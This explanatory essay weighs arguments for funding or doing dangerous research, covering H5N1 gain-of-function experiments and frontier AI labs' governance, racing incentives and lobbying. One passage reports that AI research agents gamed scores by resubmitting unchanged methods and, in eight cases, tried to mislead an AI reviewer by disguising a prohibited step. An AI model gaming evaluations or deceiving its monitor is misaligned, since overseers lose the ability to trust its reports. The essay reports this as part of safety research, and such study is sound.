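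The disagreement is easier to follow if we extend the formula for the replaceability argument. Let D be the amount by which the risky work is expected to reduce the risk of catastrophe through better defence. Let D′ be the reduction expected from spending the same money on the best safer work. Taking part is then justified, on risk alone, if

**S + a < qO + (D − D′)**

Suppose that an influenza experiment would reduce the chance of a pandemic by 0.5 percentage points, and that spending the same money on vaccine research would reduce it by 0.4 points. The experiment's advantage is only 0.1 points, so it is justified only if the risk it creates is smaller than that. Defenders of risky research tend to cite an experiment's total benefit, but the case for it depends on how much more it would reduce the risk than the alternative.

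### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Frontier AI labs use a similar argument. In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human-level ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, researchers who study only small models may miss those problems and have no way to test those methods.

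A recent experiment gives evidence on both sides. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, the agents proposed a training method, tried it on a model, looked at the score and tried again.

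The agents repaired small, open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The top-scoring methods improved all ten behaviours on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Other runs repaired all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

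Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

This counts against a broad version of the labs' claim, because researchers can make progress on deception and sycophancy with models that anyone can download. But the agents doing the research were far more capable than the models they repaired, so the study still depended on advanced AI as a tool. Paid access to those agents was enough, and it cost about $4 an hour per agent.

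Some of the evidence for the labs' claim comes from how the agents behaved. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan, for instance by disguising a prohibited step. A model with two billion parameters could hardly have run this research, so studying one would not have revealed this behaviour.

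Chen and colleagues expect more problems of this kind. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier, or because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. Their method works by improving a score, so it can't help with a failure that nobody has yet learned to measure.

They also tried the method on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent, using around 2,400 training examples. The released version scored 72 percent. This is an impressive result for so little data, but it covers only the ten failures they measured, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive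 further training. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run this experiment without the company's permission.

### Studying a model, training one and selling one

So safety researchers do sometimes need frontier models, but that doesn't mean an organisation worried about AI has to train one itself, or sell it.

How much access researchers need depends on what they are trying to learn. Anyone can study how a released model behaves by paying to use it, and outsiders could have caught Claude Opus 4.8 cheating this way. Researchers who want to retrain a model or examine its internal workings need the weights. By Raschka's figures, the models they can download are three to six months behind the leaders, which is recent enough for a lot of research but too late to warn anyone about a new model before its release. To study unreleased or partly trained models, they need a lab to give them access.

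The best reason for a safety-minded organisation to build a frontier model itself is that other labs can refuse it access to the models it most wants to examine. But building one adds another dangerous system to those that already exist. In the formula, D′ is what the organisation's researchers could have learned from other companies' models, and only what they learn beyond that helps to justify building a new one.

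Selling the model is harder to defend as research. Customers use models in ways that testers never thought of, so a lab learns something from releasing one. But a lab can begin the research without selling the model, as Anthropic did with the first version of Claude. Revenue mainly pays for the next model, so a lab that justifies sales by the revenue still has to explain why it needs that next model.

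Knowledge about H5N1 would stay useful even if every virology laboratory closed, but if every AI lab stopped training more capable models, there would be much less need to know how those models might fail. For AI labs, the knowledge argument therefore depends on the claim that someone else will build those models anyway. That claim is plausible, but it means a lab's discoveries have to reach its competitors. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so other developers can use them. A lab that kept its best safety methods to itself for commercial advantage would lose much of this justification.

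### What the work has to deliver

The results of dangerous research justify it only if they have a specific defensive use, no safer method would give the same protection, and someone is ready to use them. A funder can ask about all three before the work begins. It could have asked the H5N1 researchers which surveillance programme would look for the genetic changes they found, how quickly that programme would get sequences from the field, and what officials would do about a match. The researchers had a reasonable answer to the first question and much weaker answers to the others.

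Before it trains a model, a frontier lab could say which safety questions the model will help answer, why research on existing models can't answer them, and how other developers will get the results. A general promise to learn about safety isn't enough, because a company could make that promise about any model it wanted to sell.

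## The argument that funding or leading the work buys influence over it

People who fear a technology sometimes fund it or build it because they want a say in how it develops. This defence depends on other people making safer decisions than they otherwise would, and it can hold even if the work displaces no rival and produces no new knowledge. In the added-risk formula, those safer decisions would be one more benefit on the right-hand side.

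Access is easy to mistake for influence. A director who attends every meeting has access, and so does a chief executive who gets calls from senators. To show influence, they would have to point to a decision that went differently because they were there, preferably one that cost somebody money.

### Five routes to influence

| Route | How it could make a field safer | What would count as success |
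|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A director can question executives, vote on strategy and help dismiss the chief executive | The board stops or delays something profitable on safety grounds, and the decision stands |
| Conditions on money | A funder pays only while the lab keeps to agreed terms | The lab changes its plans to keep the money, or loses the money when it breaks the terms |
| Practices that rivals copy | A leading lab shows that a safeguard is affordable | Rivals adopt the safeguard and keep it when it becomes expensive |
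| Credibility with lawmakers | Lawmakers trust a company that understands the technology and admits its dangers | A law binds every lab and is stricter than the one lawmakers would have passed anyway |
| Hiring | Worried people take jobs where the decisions happen | Staff change a decision about a model, and the lab doesn't just replace them |

Board seats and funding conditions carry legal powers. A government can cut off a grantee that breaks the terms of its grant, as the US government did in 2024 with EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat viruses. The other routes to influence rely on persuasion until a legislature turns a company's advice into law.

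### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, recommended giving $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab building that technology (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

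OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work it funded.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research and more analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also expected the partnership to help it understand the field, meet the field's best researchers and make safety work more respectable.

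Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made conversation easier, but they also made Karnofsky a less independent overseer.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI got the better deal from Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. On this view, the money mattered little to OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion, and the benefit was an endorsement from people known for worrying about AI. Hoffman may have underestimated how much the money mattered, because OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million, which would make the grant nearly a quarter of them. That would have given Open Philanthropy more leverage than it seemed to have, but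 it would also make the grant a larger contribution to OpenAI's progress.

The seat carried real power. After Elon Musk left in early 2018, Karnofsky was one of only four directors OpenAI listed. That year OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Board discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Karnofsky changed either decision. Open Philanthropy had rightly planned to ask whether the partnership made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but the public record isn't enough to answer that question.

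Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined that September, so the board still had a member who shared many of Open Philanthropy's concerns.

### How the board lost to its own employees

On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so because the nonprofit they governed controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote.

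Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Toner, left the board.

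Altman's dismissal was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop dangerous work. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But a board that can't enforce its dismissal of a chief executive would probably struggle to stop a profitable model.

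The episode also complicates the case for hiring. Employees had more power than the directors, and they used it to bring back Sam Altman, who was making the company grow. Staff who joined to work on safety had less success. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Both team leaders left the following May, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

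In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company and the power to appoint its directors, and removed the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general also secured a safety committee that can halt the release of a model.

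The grant gave Open Philanthropy about four years of direct involvement at a formative time, followed by two years in which a former employee sat on the board. Two state officials with legal authority over charities did more than the grant to preserve the control the nonprofit still has.

### An investor with doubts about his own investments

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has said that he invested in AI labs to have a voice on safety inside them. He put his own money into DeepMind early on, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He has also funded research on AI risk for years.

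An early investor's influence may not last. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never said who was on it. DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking Google for more independence and, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, failed to get it.

By 2023 Tallinn had signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of more powerful models. He told the news site Semafor that it was good to have a lab focused on safety, but that Anthropic was also a form of proliferation. After OpenAI's board crisis, he said the world shouldn't rely on such voluntary governance schemes. These views carry some weight because he had invested in the companies and had good reason to think well of his own strategy.

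### How another careful lab can make a race more dangerous

Tallinn's worry about proliferation has a mathematical counterpart in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

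The last factor is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI. At *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

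**s = µ / (e × n)**

up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. With µ set to 1, the formula gives these risks:

| Number of teams | Risk when e = 1 | Risk when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

So a third team makes the race more dangerous even if it is no more reckless than the others. It could offset this by reducing enmity among the teams, but enmity would have to fall by a third to keep the risk where it was.

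When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions. The AI industry resembles this case because companies publish benchmark scores and the top models are only a few points apart.

Adding teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the most chances, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought it would usually be better to encourage teams to merge.

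The model leaves out most of what a safety-focused lab hopes to achieve. In the model, all the teams dread disaster equally, so there is no careless rival to improve on. Precautions always slow a team down, so it can't win customers by being safer. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters and that no government intervenes. It doesn't show whether Anthropic has made AI safer, but it does identify a downside that Anthropic's influence has to outweigh.

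### Whether rivals copy good practices

Amodei argues that a leading lab can change how its competitors behave. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. He restated the argument in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply.

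Frontier safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published the first from a major lab in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The sequence fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic was not the only influence. Outside evaluators had promoted the idea, and the British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

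Rivals also have to keep a practice when it becomes burdensome, and the evidence that they do is weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a change that Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat and noted that companies that once broadly prohibited military uses now seek them. Rivals also haven't always followed Anthropic's more demanding positions. Anthropic still supports limits on exporting advanced chips, but Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI no longer does.

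Amodei lists other sacrifices that Anthropic made, including delaying a model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and blocking many biological queries. These are good evidence that the company's concern is sincere, but weaker evidence of influence, because Anthropic could make all of them without changing what any other lab does.

Calvin listed activities that weigh against this influence, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his recent call for the industry to slow down. That may answer a charge of hypocrisy, but a lab speeds up the field through its ordinary business. Calvin also quoted Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In the racing model, a company that believes this has high enmity, which gives it a strong reason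 to cut corners if a rival gets close.

According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic described the same pressure. He wrote that the company's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

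The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some have interests of their own, including a co-founder of the rival lab xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Hendrycks runs the organisation behind the statement.

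A long list of names doesn't prove that Anthropic has failed to influence anyone. The more serious charge is that its reputation for safety helps fund the AI race. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows how much of that came from its reputation, but the company now has public shareholders who expect a return and far more money to spend on capabilities.

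Amodei's October reply to Calvin had already addressed much of this. He accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes, but said its costly safety measures far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, set a different standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether it could be right to build a technology that threatens everyone in order to do it more safely than competitors, but he was confident that anyone who tries has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

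### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Legislation is the most promising way to change those circumstances, because a law binds rivals regardless of what they think of the company that proposed it. Anthropic's best example is SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing it and had argued for a stronger version.

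On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

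Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Judges would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but the draft didn't tell them to consider the harm of leaving it available. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, but Anthropic's would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

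*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as legislation. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to revise the section on state laws but defended the role of the courts, because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz took that danger seriously but thought officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, since some AI disasters would be irreversible.

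In December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account makes deliberate deception less likely, but it gives little reassurance about a strategy that depends on what the company tells lawmakers.

The draft shows that Anthropic has access to Congress, since congressional offices asked it to help write the rules for its own industry. But it used that access to propose a bill that many safety advocates considered weaker than the one already before Congress. Its credibility also has limits. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company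 warned investors of possible "political backlash" over its views on safety.

### When influence is worth the cost

Influence justifies funding or building a feared technology only if someone can enforce it, it survives when a lot of money is at stake, and it reduces the risk by more than the participant's money, talent and competition increase it. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to enforce their decision, but it lasted less than a week once employees and investors stood to lose by it. SB 53 is more durable because a lab can't repeal it, though Congress could override it. But Anthropic would still have to show that the law is stronger than it would have been without a frontier lab's support, and that the difference justifies speeding up AI development. The attorneys general who secured a safety committee at OpenAI with the power to halt a release did so without funding the company.

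## How the risk is estimated, and by whom

All three arguments depend on how large the risks are. For experiments that make bird flu spread between ferrets, two published estimates of the chance of causing a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. Both estimates started from the same US accident records, but critics of the experiments produced the higher one and a virologist who ran some of the experiments produced the lower one.

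### How critics calculated the risk

Estimates of this kind are the product of three numbers: the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus, the chance that the infection then spreads out of control, and the number of people the resulting pandemic would kill. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) contains an example.

For the accident rate, they used reports from US laboratories that handle pathogens on a government list of especially dangerous ones. Four people had caught infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Records from the NIH infectious disease institute's own laboratories showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year.

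For the chance of spread, they cited a simulation in which 10 to 20 percent of such infections escaped control. Simpler models gave 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying that wider range by the 0.2 percent accident rate gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year, or between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a laboratory strain might kill between 1 and 60 percent of the people it infected. The upper figure is close to the death rate among confirmed human cases of H5N1. In a world of seven billion people, these ranges would mean between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake, because the paper's final totals only make sense with a figure near 20 million. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function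 Research*, quotes a summary that repeats the 2 million.

The final result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. These are averages over many possible years, almost all without a pandemic and a very few with a catastrophic one.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be wrong. It might be too high because many of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra safeguards, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. It might be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes accidents at level 3 look rarer than they were, and because some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

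### How Fouchier arrived at once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier replied the next month in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He argued that an average for US laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center, where staff handle the virus only through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, while ordinary level 3 laboratories use cabinets with open fronts. He therefore adjusted the estimate for each of his laboratory's precautions.

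| Adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, and counting per worker in a laboratory with ten of them | 14 | The US accident records |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 | Studies of flu vaccines in healthy adults |
| Giving antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
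| Vaccinated and treated staff shedding less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantining exposed staff | 100 | They would meet one person at most, instead of about 100 |
| The virus spreading less easily than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption based on tests in ferrets |

Together these factors reduce the risk about 40-million-fold. Fouchier concluded that infections in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

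Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for most of the gap. Without them, his figure would be once in about 330,000 years. He acknowledged that nobody knew how much the safety measures in the second row reduced the risk, but he assumed a reduction of at least tenfold.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if someone detected the infection quickly and the drugs worked on the new strain. They also accused Fouchier of double counting. Many of the workers in the accident records had already been vaccinated or had prompt treatment available, so some of the recorded infections had happened despite those protections.

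Fouchier also read too much into the absence of viral infections from the US records. He treated it as showing a rate below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a standard statistical rule by which zero cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent. That is not far below the 0.2 percent they had started with.

The most serious problem is that several of the safeguards can fail together. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, however strict it is. Neither measure helps if a sample leaves the building by mistake and infects someone in a laboratory whose staff don't know what they have received. US government laboratories made several mistakes of that kind in 2014.

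Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was much safer than average. When another critic, Lynn Klotz, challenged his figures, Fouchier reasonably complained in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz hadn't explained how to adjust them for the laboratory's safety measures. But no safety record could support a figure of 33 billion years. When the calculated risk is that low, the main risk comes from whatever the calculation leaves out, such as a mislabelled tube or an employee who steals a sample.

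Fouchier also argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and so were unlikely to spread as well among people, though Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that he had once described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If he was right, the experiments were safer but also less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which they still considered exceptionally high, and three out of four warnings based on those strains would lead health officials to prepare for the wrong virus.

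### The assessment the US government paid for

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake in the outcome to direct the official risk assessment. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, for $1.1 million and received a 1,001-page draft in December 2015, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon had no experiments of its own to protect, but NIH had funded the disputed research. The NSABB advised on the study's design, according to its 2016 draft report.

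*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises the method. Gryphon first mapped how an accident could infect someone outside containment. It then modelled whether the infection would start a local outbreak, whether that outbreak would escape local control, and how many people would fall ill or die. Because many inputs were uncertain, it ran the models repeatedly with values drawn from a range. It also assessed deliberate attacks and thefts, and compared the benefits of the research with those of the alternatives.

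Gryphon mostly measured how much more dangerous a modified virus would be than a natural one. It found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. The greatest danger came from a flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. Such a virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. For bird flu, only making the virus more transmissible between people significantly increased the risk.

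These findings support the critics' focus on transmissibility, but also the virologists' complaint that gain-of-function research as a whole is much less dangerous than its worst examples.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had calculated only the risk of accidents, as had Fouchier. Casagrande reported that theft could matter as much. Laboratory workers get health checks, and their employers can isolate them after an accident, but nobody monitors a member of the public whom a thief secretly infects. One such theft every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as accidents do.

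In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), two of Gryphon's analysts wrote that they couldn't calculate the absolute risk (the actual chance of an accident) that NIH had asked for, because the data didn't exist. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and apparently didn't know how many high-containment laboratories it had.

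Human error was the largest source of risk. In one of Gryphon's scenarios, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm for a failed exhaust fan than the fan was to fail. But Gryphon had to borrow error rates mainly from aerospace and nuclear power, because Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source that had measured human error in biological laboratories. They suggested spending $5 million a year on safety research and accident tracking, about 0.1% of the NIH infectious disease institute's budget.

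Others produced absolute figures from Gryphon's work anyway. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, quotes a passage from the draft in which Gryphon supposed that three infections had gone unreported across 100 flu laboratories, though it knew of no actual cases. On that assumption, an accident would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

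Klotz took the same assumed infections, spread them over the 20 years the laboratories had operated, and reduced the rate to allow for better containment. He then applied Gryphon's 0.4 percent chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic, which he supposed would kill 90 million people. This gave about 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year for research on transmissible H5N1. Klotz thought the true figure might be 50 times higher, but said even 16 would be enough for an ethics board to reject a study on human volunteers.

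Estimates of expected deaths per laboratory-year include at least 2,000 (Lipsitch and Inglesby) and 16 (Klotz, using mostly Gryphon's numbers). Fouchier's probability gives less than a twentieth of one death, even if a pandemic would kill 1.6 billion people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* treats Gryphon's report as implying a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that US research of this kind will accidentally cause a pandemic. The paper multiplies that by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries. The result needs a caveat, because Gryphon's own analysts said they could provide only relative risks.

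### What the accident record can show

The available records show that most laboratory accidents infect no one. US laboratories filed 639 reports of releases of listed pathogens between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved an infected worker. None of the workers died or infected anyone else.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites more than 50 documented human-caused exposures to very dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include laboratory-linked outbreaks of smallpox in Birmingham, England, in the late 1970s, and of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. These outbreaks killed few people, but they show that a virus can spread from a laboratory to the public.

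The most important case may be the flu epidemic of 1977. The virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, although flu viruses normally change from year to year. Many researchers therefore suspect that it had been stored in a freezer and was released by a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, that laboratories in 1977 had few of today's safeguards, and that researchers were then testing flu strains on people. Those are good reasons not to use 1977 to estimate the accident rate in a modern laboratory, but if the epidemic did come from research, scientists have already caused at least one global outbreak.

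Nobody has settled whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. Many of the first known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live mammals, and most virologists who have published on the question favour a natural origin. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and Wuhan also has a laboratory that studied related bat coronaviruses. People who suspect an accident point to that coincidence and to the records China has withheld, though they haven't shown that the laboratory had the virus before the outbreak. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group leaned towards an animal origin but said it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak without more information from China. US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

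If the virus came from a laboratory, that one accident killed more people than all other known laboratory accidents combined, and very low estimates of the risk from laboratories in general would be hard to defend. A laboratory origin still wouldn't prove that gain-of-function research was to blame, because a researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting or studying it.

### How much risk people have said they would accept

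Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much to go ahead. Scientists have rarely named a figure for that limit.

Arthur Compton was one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled him telling her that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that calculation had put the chance slightly lower. AI Impacts multiplies Compton's limit by the world population in 1945 to get about 7,000 expected deaths.

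The origin of Compton's figure is unclear. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found that the Manhattan Project's technical report argued convincingly against a runaway reaction but gave no probability for one. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and it was far too large. The figure is still useful as a record of what a senior scientist considered tolerable during a world war.

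Kent was mainly concerned with the collider that opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In 1999 physicists examined whether it could produce a hypothetical type of matter that would consume the planet. There were strong theoretical reasons to think it couldn't. As a further check, one group used astronomical observations to calculate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe was below two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called that bound "safe and stringent".

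Kent multiplied the bound by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that officials would never have approved the collider if they had known it would kill exactly 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. A second group gave several bounds, the most cautious of which, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths.

| Figure | Probability | Expected deaths among people then alive |
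|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit for the atomic bomb | 3 in a million | 7,000 |
| The second group's most cautious bound for the collider | 1 in 100,000 over ten years | 60,000 |
| The first group's main bound for the collider | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 120 |
| Kent's proposed limit, ignoring future generations | 1 in a million billion per year | 0.000006 per year |

An upper bound on a risk is the most the risk could be, not an estimate of its actual size. Kent accepted that the true risk from the collider was probably zero, but he argued that anyone who relies only on an upper bound should be willing to go ahead even if the real risk were as high as the bound.

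He based his proposed limit on British rules for nuclear waste, under which an accident that might kill about five people was meant to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. Applying the same standard to the whole of humanity gives his figure of one in a million billion. Counting future generations would make the limit ten million times stricter.

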